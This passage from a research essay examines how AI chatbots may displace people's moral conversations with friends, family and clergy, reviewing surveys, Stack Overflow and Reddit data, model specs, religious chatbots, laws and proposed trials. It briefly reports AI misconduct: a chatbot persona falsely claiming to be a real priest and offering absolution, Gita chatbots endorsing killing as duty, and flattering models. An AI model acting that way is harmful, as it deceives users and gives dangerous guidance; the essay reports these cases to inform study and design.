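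AI companies also withdraw individual models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Users lose a familiar adviser but can ask its successor the same questions, so researchers can learn little from a withdrawal about what users would do without AI. They could still learn whether people return to their friends when a less agreeable model replaces one that flattered them. When a company announces a withdrawal in advance, researchers can ask users whom they confide in, both before the withdrawal and again a few months later.

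## Measuring change in families, congregations and other communities

Trials and panel studies usually miss spillover because researchers seldom question the people AI users have stopped asking for moral advice. If the daughter joined a trial, the researchers would learn nothing about how her sister or the parish was affected.

### Why trials on individuals miss part of the loss

A conversation about a dilemma involves at least two people, so when AI replaces that conversation, everyone involved loses it. Suppose each of ten friends has one dilemma a month and discusses it separately with three of the others, and the requests are spread evenly across the group. The group has 30 such conversations a month, and each friend takes part in six, three about their own dilemma and three about other friends' dilemmas. Then four of them start taking their own dilemmas to a chatbot instead, but still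 listen when the others come to them.

| | Conversations a month before | After four stop asking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four who stop asking | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Each of the six who still ask | 6 | 4.7 | −1.3 |
| The whole circle | 30 | 18 | −12 |

The six who still ask have not changed their own behaviour, yet a third of the lost conversations are theirs. A researcher who compared the two sets of friends afterwards would find a difference of 2.7 conversations and conclude that AI had reduced each user's total by that amount. Each user actually lost four, but the comparison group had lost conversations too, which made the difference smaller. Recruiting strangers from all over the country avoids this error, but the study then doesn't measure what the users' friends lose.

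Groups that meet can also collapse suddenly. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes how the economist Thomas Schelling popularised the idea that some activities, such as faculty seminars, continue only while enough people take part. Some religious groups have a formal minimum, such as the ten adults that Jewish communal prayer traditionally requires.

Suppose the ten friends also meet once a month to talk about whatever is troubling them. Three live far away and come only if at least eight people attend. Another three come only if at least five attend, and the remaining four need only three. If two of those four drop out because they now ask AI, eight people still attend and the meetings continue. If a third drops out for the same reason, attendance falls to seven and the three who live far away stop coming. That leaves four people, which is too few for the three who want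 at least five. They stop coming too, and the meetings end because only one friend is left.

Friends might keep a shrinking group going by meeting less often or inviting someone new. AI could even help if it gave a shy member the confidence to come. But a trial that reported only the average effect per user would not show whether a group had shrunk or stopped meeting altogether.

Economists have measured a similar spillover from microfinance. *Changes in Social Network Structure*, by Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, studied 75 villages in Karnataka, India, where people often borrowed from neighbours. A microfinance lender entered 43 of the villages. The study compared household networks in 2006 and 2012 and found that villages with the lender had lost more ties than the others, including ties through which people gave each other advice. Households that were unlikely to take a loan lost the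 most informal borrowing.

The researchers' explanation is that people form many ties through chance meetings while out socialising, so when some villagers need their neighbours less and go out less, everyone else meets fewer people. The average effect may have been small. *Identifying Socially Disruptive Policies* (2023) estimates it at about 1% fewer connections. The lender chose which villages to enter, so those villages may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't see. Still, the study shows how people can lose ties because of a new service they never use, and that researchers can detect this if they question whole communities.

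### Six measures and the flaw in each

Researchers could look for community effects in several kinds of data, many of which organisations already collect for other purposes.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Number of confidants | Whether people have fewer others to discuss important matters with | Answers depend heavily on the wording and on how hard the interviewer presses for names |
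| Time-use diaries | Whether people spend less time together | Someone who discusses a divorce while cooking may write down only "cooking" |
| Requests for pastoral care | Whether clergy hear about fewer troubles | Few clergy keep comparable records, and a new priest can change the number by himself |
| Attendance at services or meetings | Whether a group is shrinking | People may keep attending long after they stop confiding in anyone there |
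| Volunteering | Whether people still help each other | Hours also depend on jobs, health and how many organisations are recruiting |
| Calls to helplines | Whether people in distress still turn to a human stranger | Staffing limits how many calls get through, and chatbots may send callers as well as replace them |

Requests for pastoral care are the closest measure of demand for moral guidance. Attendance is much easier to count but would probably change last, because people go to church for many reasons besides advice. Helpline figures are especially hard to interpret. If chatbots kept 100 people from calling a helpline and referred 100 others who then called, the total would stay the same even though the callers had changed.

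When researchers question both people in a family relationship, they should compare the answers rather than average them. One sister may feel that the two talk as much as ever, while the other has noticed that they now discuss only practical arrangements.

### The confidants who seemed to disappear

The best-known count of confidants shows how badly such counts can go wrong. In 1985 and again in 2004, the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of US adults, asked people to name those with whom they had "discussed matters important to you" over the past six months. *Social isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) reported that the share of people with no such confidant had nearly tripled, from about one in ten to one in four. The average number of confidants had fallen from 2.94 to 2.08, according to the Pew Research Center, which later investigated whether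 the internet and mobile phones were responsible.

Smith-Lovin told Duke Today (2006) that the change was "not good for our society". A commentator in CBS News' *The Lonely States Of America* expected the paper to do something like what the 1964 Surgeon General's report did for smoking, but for isolation.

In 2009 the sociologist Claude Fischer argued in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* that the collapse was almost certainly an artefact of the survey. Other questions in the GSS showed little change. In 2002, only 5% of respondents said they had no friends or relatives they felt close enough to discuss personal problems with, even though the question excluded colleagues and family at home. In 2004, 80% of those who named no confidant said they kept in touch with at least three people.

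Even among respondents who belonged to at least four types of organisation, the share naming no confidant rose from under 3% in 1987 to 15% in 2004. Fischer suspected that the interview had worn people out. In 2004 the question about confidants came near the end, after a long series of questions about organisations, and interviewers followed up each name with further questions. The survey's staff also found 41 people whom they had wrongly recorded as naming nobody, too few to explain the result.

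In their reply, *Models and Marginals*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009) agreed that the 2004 data overcounted people with no confidants, as they had warned in the original paper. They estimated that 208 of the 356 cases recorded in 2004 were spurious, as were 42 of the 136 from 1985. After removing these, they still found that the share of people with no confidants had risen from about 6% to 10%. If their model is right, the increase is real but far less than a tripling.

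Later researchers found more problems. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin showed that some interviewers had recorded improbably high numbers of isolated people, according to a summary reproduced in *Buddy system* (Lewis, 2013). Lee and Bearman (2017) noticed that the interviews took place during a bitter presidential election. The number of confidants people named dropped sharply around the first televised debate, apparently because people took "important matters" to mean politics. Someone who discussed her marriage with three friends but never talked about the election might have named nobody.

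A survey that asked the same question today could again falsely show a collapse in the number of confidants, and people would probably blame AI. To prevent this, researchers could use the same interview method every year, randomly vary where the question appears in the survey, and assign interviewers at random. Asking about specific situations would also help. Respondents would need to list people and AI separately, because some might count a chatbot as a confidant.

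### Trust in AI and visits to the pastor

The most widely reported figures on congregations come from Barna, a US company that researches religion. It surveyed 1,514 US adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors that December. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30% of adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Among practising Christians, 34% agreed and 60% disagreed.

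Practising Christians were far more willing than pastors to trust AI's advice. For example, 54% would trust it about having a sense of meaning or purpose, compared with 6% of pastors. Yet 72% of practising Christians were concerned that AI would replace pastors or other spiritual leaders, compared with 63% of pastors. The 34% of practising Christians who considered AI's advice as trustworthy as a pastor's and the 72% who were concerned about replacement add up to 106%, so at least 6% must have been in both groups.

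Published figures differ on the share of millennials, roughly people now in their thirties and early forties, who consider AI as trustworthy as a pastor. Barna's May 2026 article gives 44%, and Christianity Daily gives 40%. Barna's *Insights on Tech, Media and Faith in 2026* (2026), published in February, gives "two in five" for both millennials and Gen Z, the generation after them. All of these figures come from the November 2025 survey, so the higher figure in May isn't evidence that millennials' trust rose after February. Barna's articles don't explain the difference, which might reflect a correction or a change in weighting. The difference hardly matters for most purposes. If about 400 of the adults surveyed were millennials, the margin of error would be around 5 percentage points, so "about four in ten" is as precise as the survey allows. For the same reason, the survey is weak evidence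 that millennials trust AI more than Gen Z, whose figure was 39%.

None of these figures shows that fewer people are visiting their pastors. Suppose a congregation has 200 members and 34%, or 68 people, consider AI as trustworthy as the pastor. If 20 members took a personal problem to the pastor last year, anywhere from none to all of them could be among the 68. The survey result is therefore compatible with the pastor losing all of these visits or none.

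The question also asks people to compare two sources, so someone who trusts neither can agree with the statement. Christianity Daily reports that 27% of non-Christians agreed, and most of them probably weren't visiting a pastor anyway. Religious people who use AI may add it to their other advisers, as Zheng et al. believe. Worry about replacement is no better as evidence, because people can worry about something that never happens.

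Barna carried out the research with Gloo, which sells AI products to churches and other religious organisations. Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* presents the results alongside a description of the company's own "values-aligned" AI platform. Gloo benefits when churches see AI as something they need to respond to, though this doesn't make the figures wrong. A more useful survey would ask pastors every year how many people had come to them with a personal problem in the past month.

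### Programmers who stopped asking each other

The clearest measured case of AI drawing people away from a community is Stack Overflow, a website where people post programming questions and volunteers answer them in public. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, estimated how many visitors the site would have had if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022. They based the estimate on a combination of other popular websites whose traffic had closely followed Stack Overflow's before the release. By this estimate, the site lost about a million visitors a day, or 12% of its traffic, within a few months.

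The number of questions also fell compared with the same months a year earlier, especially on topics with plenty of public material that ChatGPT could have learned from. Newer users were the most likely to stop posting. The remaining questions used more long words, which Burtch and colleagues took as a sign that they were harder. Later research summarised by Knowledge at Wharton similarly found that, after ChatGPT's release, questions on familiar combinations of topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

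The losses have since become much larger. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected, and found a 25% fall in activity. According to PPC Land (2026), programmers posted 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. In July 2026 they posted 1,442, down from 207,204 in March 2014, the site's busiest month.

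That decline began before ChatGPT, and some users blame the site's unfriendly moderators. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of questions fell by an average of about 8% a year. If it had kept falling at that rate, the site would have had just over a million questions in 2025, almost ten times the actual number. That earlier trend therefore explains only a small part of the drop, although other changes since 2022 may also have contributed.

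Burtch and colleagues found no comparable fall in programming communities on Reddit, where members have stronger social bonds. They concluded that this "social fabric" protects a community, because people come for company as well as answers. If that is right, a parish or a circle of friends should decline less than Stack Overflow did. A rival explanation is that people find it easier to confide in a machine that doesn't judge them, in which case the most personal communities might be the first to lose members.

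We can't yet tell from the Reddit evidence which of these explanations is right. *The Impact of ChatGPT on People's Engagement with Online Advice Communities* (Gao and Hahn, 2025) compared 17 communities that give advice on subjects such as relationships, careers and health with themselves a year earlier. The 8.3% fall it reported could be an effect of ChatGPT or part of a decline that was already under way. Burtch and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on Reddit. By contrast, *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?* (Koonchanok, 2026) found no immediate drop in students asking each other to explain questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. It also found faster growth in requests for advice on how to prepare.

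*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* accounts more carefully for trends that predate ChatGPT. Its researchers compared each type of community with 90 hobby communities over the same months. They then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when any apparent effect must have had another cause. This check showed that one apparent case of displacement continued an older trend. Posts in communities devoted to idle curiosity fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling at about 18% a year for at least five years.

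Results were least clear for the communities closest to moral guidance. The researchers grouped 29 communities where people mainly want a human response, including ones for grief, divorce and relationship advice. After ChatGPT's release, posts there fell by about 2% relative to the hobby communities, a difference that could easily be chance. A fall that small was not unusual, since the estimates at the earlier dates ranged from a loss of 17% to a gain of 27%. Those estimates averaged a gain of about 11% a year, so ChatGPT might have stopped the communities' growth, but they varied too much to show that it did.

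Post counts are also less reliable now because AI may have written some of the posts. The researchers estimated that by 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in communities for factual questions than in hobby communities. The number of posts in a support group could therefore stay the same while fewer people used it.

Stack Overflow shows that AI can displace a large share of the questions people ask each other when they mainly want a correct answer. It is much weaker evidence about the daughter and her sister, whose relationship began long before either needed the other's advice.

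### Comparing congregations over time

ChatGPT reached most of the world at about the same time, so researchers have few places without it for comparison. Comparing towns that took up AI quickly with towns that took it up slowly could mislead, because early users tend to be younger, and younger towns may have been losing churchgoers faster anyway. A better approach would be to stagger when communities start using AI.

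Suppose a denomination plans to offer its members a free AI adviser. It could choose half of its congregations at random to receive the adviser this year and give it to the others two years later. Many members would already use a chatbot, so researchers would first need to check that the offer increased the number of moral questions people asked AI. If it did, they could compare the two groups of congregations on how many members brought a personal problem to the pastor, how many people each member confided in, and how many small groups were still meeting.

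To measure spillover, the researchers could vary how many members of each congregation are offered the AI adviser. *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* (2025) describes a similar trial, which gave an education programme to everyone in some villages, some people in others and nobody in the rest. Comparing people who missed out in the partly covered villages with people in villages that got nothing shows the programme's effect on people who did not receive it. The same comparison across congregations would show whether members without the AI adviser had lost confidants because their friends had it.

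Such a study needs more people than an ordinary trial, because members of one congregation share a pastor and often resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of people questioned in each congregation and r measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more than strangers to 1 for identical. With 40 people per congregation and an r of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95. Detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations would then take about 770 people in each half of the study, instead of 260. That means roughly 20 congregations in each half, and more if only some members used the adviser.

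The delayed group lets researchers separate the effect of AI from older declines. Church attendance in the United States was falling long before chatbots, and Barna reports that consistent attendance has not yet recovered. Researchers could subtract that decline with difference-in-differences, the method Yuan and colleagues used for Replika users. Suppose pastors in both halves of the study averaged 200 conversations about personal problems in the year before it began. If a year later the average is 180 where members have the AI adviser and 190 in the delayed group, the adviser accounts for 10 of the 20 conversations lost per pastor, apart from chance differences between the two halves.

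Researchers who can't assign congregations at random could still use this method, but they would need several years of records from before AI arrived. They could run the same analysis on those earlier years, as the Reddit researchers did. If it showed an "effect" of AI in 2018, the two sets of congregations were already following different trends.

Dividing conversations by the number of people who attend can also help. If a parish loses 5% of its attendees and 5% of its pastoral conversations, those who remain are confiding in their priest as often as before. But if people left because they preferred AI for guidance, this calculation would hide the loss, so researchers should report the totals as well.

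## Choosing between referring people to others and engaging directly

Developers have to decide how their chatbots will answer moral questions long before researchers finish measuring displacement. A reply can refer the daughter to another person, help her think the question through, or do both. That choice could affect how well she decides about the care home and whether her sister hears about it.

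### Five replies to the same question

In the invented replies below, the daughter has described her mother's falls and asked, "Am I selfish if I move her into a home?"

| Design | Reply |
|---|---|
| Decline and refer | "I can't tell you what is right here. A counsellor, or someone in your family or faith community, could help you think it through." |
| Answer briefly and refer | "No. Moving a parent who isn't safe at home can be a loving choice. Your sister knows your mother well, so talk to her before you decide." |
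| Engage while encouraging human ties | "Wanting some of your own life back doesn't make the move wrong. I'd think more about whether she could be safe at home, and what you would still do for her afterwards. Does your sister know how torn you are? I can help you write to her." |
| Question without answering | "What would your mother lose by moving, and what would your children lose if she stayed? Which would you find harder to explain to them later?" |
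| Adviser within one tradition | "The commandment to honour your mother doesn't oblige you to do all the caring yourself. It does oblige you not to abandon her. Visit often, and pray with her when you do." |

These designs differ in how much of the moral question the chatbot tries to answer and in whether it directs the user to another person. Developers can make these two choices separately. For example, the religious adviser could add the parish priest's phone number, and the questioning chatbot could ask who else should have a say.

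Engagement and referral still conflict in some cases. The daughter may feel after the third reply that she has talked about the problem enough and never write to her sister, or she may respond to the first reply by opening another chatbot. A conversation can also move from one design to another. For example, a chatbot might suggest talking to the sister, learn that the two haven't spoken since Christmas, and then discuss the question with the daughter directly.

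### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: serving what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting human agency and acting with care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear. Users and developers can change most of the rules, which are defaults.

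The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that applies well to moral guidance. According to the passage, a model should consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked or to a chance to think more carefully. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. A chatbot following this passage could ask the daughter whether she will later wish she had consulted her sister, but it could not refuse to help until she had done so.

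The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* included a rule called "Respect real-world ties". It barred the model from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for meaningful contact with other people, and neither users nor developers could switch it off. In one example, a user feels like cutting off all their friends. In the approved reply, the chatbot sympathises, warns that this could leave the user lonelier, and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel. In the rejected reply, it agrees that people let you down and invites the user to focus on the chatbot instead.

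In another example, someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. The approved reply leaves the decision to the user and asks when their feelings began to change, but it doesn't suggest talking to anyone, even the boyfriend. The rejected reply tells them to end the relationship. On contested public questions such as euthanasia, the 2025 edition told the model to describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side, although it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

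Mowshowitz compared the two editions and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. He regrets that OpenAI removed sections about loving humanity and being curious, which he thinks the company mistook for matters of style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The daughter's case is a hard one, because respecting her wish for a private answer at midnight may mean leaving her sister out.

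Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as that of a programmer who wants working code without a lesson in how to write it. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having "other beneficial sources of support in their life". The constitution also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. It considers fostering isolation corrosive, but it also considers paternalism and moralising disrespectful. Users can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help if there are no signs that they are at risk.

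The constitution rejects a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions. Anthropic believes that training a model in even a narrow habit can change its character more broadly. A model that followed this rule even when it didn't help the user might learn to care more about covering itself than about helping. Anthropic concedes in its announcement of the constitution that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test. This matters for displacement because outsiders could easily check whether a model always refers users to other people, but much less easily whether it does so at the right moments.

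Neither company's standard fully covers spillover. The daughter could satisfy OpenAI's idea of agency by making a free and well-informed choice without speaking to anyone. She might also endorse her use of Claude on reflection, because it is kind and saves her an argument, but that test leaves out her sister, who would have liked to be asked. OpenAI's value of care does extend to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work, so a model could take the sister into account.

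In October 2025, OpenAI described work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards support from others. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. The related announcement includes emotional reliance on AI among the areas OpenAI worked on, and friends and family as well as professionals among the people ChatGPT might direct users to. The figures measure the quality of replies, so a reply that recommends calling a friend could meet the standard whether or not the user makes the call.

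According to another document, from March 2026, OpenAI intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. This matters because a successful referral may end the conversation, so a company that rewarded its model for longer conversations would be training it to avoid referrals.

### What religious and philosophical advisers have changed

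Anthropic has also asked outsiders what good character in an AI would be like. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that about 15 religious thinkers met the company in late March 2026, and that a meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. The company hopes the talks will inform the constitution, the values it trains Claude to have, and the behaviour it tests for. It doesn't want to align Claude with any single tradition.

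Anthropic has reported one practical result so far. In a session on neuroscience and character, participants kept returning to how mentors serve as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to act against their values. Staff then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. The company doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool.

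That experiment concerns Claude's own conduct, and Anthropic has not reported any change in how Claude talks to users about their families, friends or clergy. But the idea behind it supports referring people to others. If people form their characters partly through mentors, a chatbot that takes over a mentor's work should be careful not to displace the person's relationship with the mentor.

Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part, told Scientific American that the company seemed sincere. He also said a question came up in his meeting about what to do with people's comments. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, would rather judge companies by their conduct and business incentives than by their intentions. By her standard, the useful evidence would be a change in Claude's replies that participants had asked for, particularly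 one that reduced use of Anthropic's product.

### Why sending people to each other can help or fail

Referral helps most when another person can do something a chatbot can't, such as when the daughter's sister can look after their mother at weekends. The daughter loses very little by talking to her sister first if she was going to decide next week anyway.

It also gives some protection against bad advice. The chatbot has heard only the daughter's side and may be too ready to agree with her. If she then talks to her sister, she may learn what she left out. For this purpose, a referral to someone affected by the decision may be more useful than one to a professional, who would also hear only the daughter's account.

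But Varadarajan and colleagues found that many people who bring their problems to AI have no one they trust to talk to or can't afford professional help. Telling them to confide in a friend or see a therapist may only remind them of what they lack. An AI would help more by suggesting a free, realistic option, such as a carers' group that meets on Thursdays, and helping them get through the first visit.

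Some people would be worse off if they turned to the people close to them for advice. A gay teenager who asks a chatbot whether he should come out to his parents could lose his home if it persuades him to tell them. A woman whose husband controls her may be in danger if he learns that she has thought of leaving. A chatbot can't detect these risks from a first message, so to refer someone safely, it may first have to ask who has been kind to them in the past.

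A professional can also be the wrong person to ask. The daughter may have no mental health problem, and while a therapist might help her live with the decision, they would usually avoid telling her what she owes her mother. If an AI suggests therapy for every difficult choice, users may come to see ordinary guilt as an illness and not discuss it with friends and relatives.

Finally, users learn to ignore suggestions that appear under every answer. "Consider speaking to a trusted friend or professional" could follow a question about a care home, an affair or a quarrel over parking, so it gives no sign that anyone has thought about this case. A suggestion to ask the sister which weekends she could manage is harder to dismiss, and it gives the daughter something definite to say when she rings.

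### Friends and therapists, but rarely clergy

A chatbot that often refers people to others may still overlook some who could help. The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, a group of researchers at four US universities, used a set of questions called the AllFaith Benchmark to test how AI models treat religion. Brigham Young University (BYU), which leads the group, says the questions came from ChatGPT transcripts and from members of faith communities.

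In May 2026 the researchers asked 1,125 US adults whether they expected answers to ethical and personal questions to mention religion, and collected 11,250 ratings. They then checked how often 14 models mentioned it. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports the results by topic.

| Topic | People expected religion in the answer | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
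| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

Axios quotes David Wingate, the computer scientist who leads the research, saying that the models refer people to friends, family, teachers or a therapist but not to "a pastor, a rabbi, an imam, or a spiritual leader". If that pattern holds in ordinary use, AI could redirect moral questions away from clergy even when it refers people to each other. A grieving Catholic who would have gone to her priest might see a counsellor instead. The number of conversations between people would stay the same, but her priest would not know that she was grieving.

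The gap in the table compares a share of people with a share of answers, so it doesn't directly measure how far the models fall short. If 45% of people expected religion in the answer to each ethics question, a model that never mentioned it would match 55% of expectations. A model that closed the gap by mentioning religion in a random 45% of answers would match only about 51%. For grief, by the same calculation, mentioning religion more often would match more expectations. Always mentioning it would match 59%, while mentioning it in a random 16% of answers would match about 44%.

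People may also expect an answer to mention religion without wanting it to, and an atheist who has just lost her son might find such a mention hurtful. The researchers accept this and argue for what they call calibration, which means recognising when religious help is relevant without assuming that the user wants it. In practice, a chatbot could ask the daughter whether she values the view of anyone in her family, among her friends or at a place of worship, so that she could mention her priest without the chatbot assuming she has one.

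Adding religion carelessly could create a different problem, bias between faiths. The consortium also asked models about converting from one faith to another and found that they encouraged some conversions more than others. Nearly every model favoured Catholicism and was biased against Jehovah's Witnesses. BYU reports that Grok, made by xAI, had the strongest biases and that models from Anthropic and Meta had the weakest. A model with these biases might also recommend some congregations more strongly than others.

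The four universities in the consortium all have religious affiliations, and its members say openly that they want AI to support faith. That doesn't undermine the counts, but it is a reason for researchers with other commitments to repeat them. Those researchers could start by publishing how often models suggest each kind of adviser, since the reported percentages cover any mention of religion, not referrals to clergy specifically.

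### Religious chatbots and other direct advisers

Direct engagement is more useful than referral for someone who has no one to ask or can't yet face asking. A man ashamed of an affair may need to tell a chatbot about it before he can tell his wife. Direct engagement also treats the daughter as an adult who deserves a reply to her question. She may take a suggestion to ring her sister more seriously from a chatbot that has dealt with the substance of her problem than from one that declined to discuss it.

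Chatbots built around one tradition engage with people most directly. Several chatbots called GitaGPT, the first of which appeared in India in early 2023, answer personal questions using the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture in which the god Krishna advises the warrior Arjuna. Some gurus have also lent their names to AI. The wellness author Deepak Chopra offers a digital version of himself based on his work, and the foundation of the Indian guru Sadhguru has added AI answers drawn from his teachings to a meditation app.

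An advantage of these products over general assistants is that users know roughly whose values shape the advice. Howell worried about people who take moral advice without knowing the values behind it. Someone who consults GitaGPT has chosen the Gita and can check the answer against the text. A believer may also get a fuller reply about duty, prayer or karma than a cautious general assistant would give.

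But having a text to draw on doesn't prevent a chatbot from misapplying it. The news outlet Rest of World reported in 2023 that three Gita chatbots had said it was acceptable to kill someone if doing so was one's dharma, or duty. In the scripture, Krishna urges Arjuna to fight a battle against his own relatives. Hindus have long debated what this means for ordinary life, and Gandhi read the battle as a struggle within each person. A chatbot that turns the scripture straight into personal advice leaves out that debate, which a teacher would know, and doesn't ask why the person wants to know, as a teacher probably would.

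A chatbot that speaks as a religious figure can also seem to have authority it lacks. In April 2024 the US organisation Catholic Answers launched Father Justin, an AI character meant to explain Church teaching. His priest's collar suggested that he could also do a priest's work, and users reported that he claimed to be a real priest and offered them absolution, which only a priest can give. Within days the organisation removed the collar and the title.

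The bereaved family in Chennai still use ChatGPT because their second guru has so little time. A bot that imitated him could answer them at any hour in something like his words. But a faithful copy of their first guru would have told the mother, at any hour, that karma had killed her daughter. Copying an adviser spreads his mistakes as well as his wisdom, and the copy can't see the mother's face and reconsider, as he might have.

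The guru also knows less about his followers when they use the bot, unless its makers design it to keep him involved. A chatbot run by a congregation could keep the priest more involved than ChatGPT could. It could check when he is free, offer to arrange a visit, and, with the daughter's permission, tell him what she is struggling with. It would then be both engaging with her directly and referring her to a particular person. But parishioners who chose AI for its privacy might stop using a chatbot they thought reported to the priest.

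### What the law requires

Laws on chatbots mostly deal with suicide, children and deception. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

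SB 243 has no general exemption for assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, and people use these assistants for much more than that. Whether the law covers them therefore depends on whether they can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. They plausibly can, because many people already turn to them for company and they remember past conversations, but a company could argue that it never designed its assistant for companionship.

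New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires crisis referrals. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which makes it easier for makers of general assistants to argue that it doesn't apply to them. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from providing therapy. It exempts faith-based counselling by clergy, and answering a question about what a daughter owes her mother isn't therapy.

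The European Union's AI Act covers general assistants more clearly. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. All of these US and EU rules would allow a chatbot to discuss the daughter's family with her every night for a year without ever suggesting that she talk to them.

A Chinese proposal comes closer to addressing displacement. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator published draft rules for services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The rules would forbid companies from making the replacement of social interaction a design goal. A rule about goals is hard to enforce, though, because a company can displace many conversations without intending to.

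### Whether people follow referrals

Companies can easily count how often their chatbots refer people to others. Anthropic's 2025 study of support and advice had a category for referrals, and from July 2027 California will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. Neither count shows what users did next. Varadarajan and colleagues found that users had more contact with trusted people if their chatbots had suggested it, but their survey can't show that the suggestions caused it.

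The best existing test is a randomised trial by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) on Koko, an emotional support app, with users whose posts suggested they were in danger. Everyone received referrals to crisis services. Some also had a short automated exchange in which the app asked what might stop them from using the services and responded to their reasons.

Only 21.8% of users said they were very likely to use the crisis services they were referred to. Just wanting to chat was one of the most common reasons for not using them. Adding an exchange to the referral was associated with a 23% increase in reported use of crisis services. If 30 in 100 people would have used them after an ordinary referral, about 37 would have done so after the longer one.

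Only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up a few hours later, so the result could partly reflect who replied. A crisis line also differs from a sister because it has no stake in the caller's decision and no ongoing relationship with her. Still, the trial gives a reason to think referrals work better when a chatbot asks what is holding someone back. If the daughter says her sister will only criticise her, the chatbot could help her plan how to open the conversation.

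### A trial of the designs

To compare designs, researchers could recruit participants as in the trial of moral guidance outlined earlier, again asking each one whom they could talk to. They would then randomly assign each participant to one of four versions of the same chatbot.

| | Doesn't suggest a person | Suggests a particular person |
|---|---|---|
| Gives facts only | Explains the options and costs | Gives the same facts and suggests talking to the sister |
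| Works through the moral question | Discusses what the daughter owes her mother and children | Discusses the same question and offers to help with a message to the sister |

This arrangement separates the effect of engagement from the effect of referral. Comparing only the first and third replies from the earlier table would not show whether a difference came from the moral discussion, the mention of the sister or the offer to help write to her. Other groups could test chatbots that only ask questions, or that advise within a tradition the participant already follows.

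The main early outcome would be whether participants discussed the decision with someone they knew in the following week. If 50% did so without a suggestion and 60% with one, the rule of thumb for percentages gives about 396 people on each side of the comparison. Each side combines two of the four groups, so 198 people per group would be enough, or 792 in total.

Testing whether a suggestion works better after a real discussion than after a list of facts would take about four times as many people, or roughly 3,200, because researchers would need to detect a 10-point gap between two differences. The same number would be enough to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations on how connected participants feel three months later. If a quarter of participants dropped out, researchers would need to start with about 4,300.

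The quality of a decision is harder to measure. Researchers could ask participants after three months whether they would make the same choice again, but bad luck can make a sound decision look wrong. For example, the daughter's mother might catch pneumonia in her first week at an excellent home. Researchers should therefore also record participants' reasons when they decide. Judges who don't know which chatbot each person used could then check whether those reasons took account of everyone affected and the available facts. The judges should hold different moral views, since otherwise participants would score well mainly for agreeing with the researchers.

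The people affected could judge the decision too. The mother could say whether anyone had listened to her, and the sister whether she had heard about the move before it happened. If the daughter felt sure about a decision that shocked everyone else, a survey of users might count it as a success even though a survey of families might count it as a failure.

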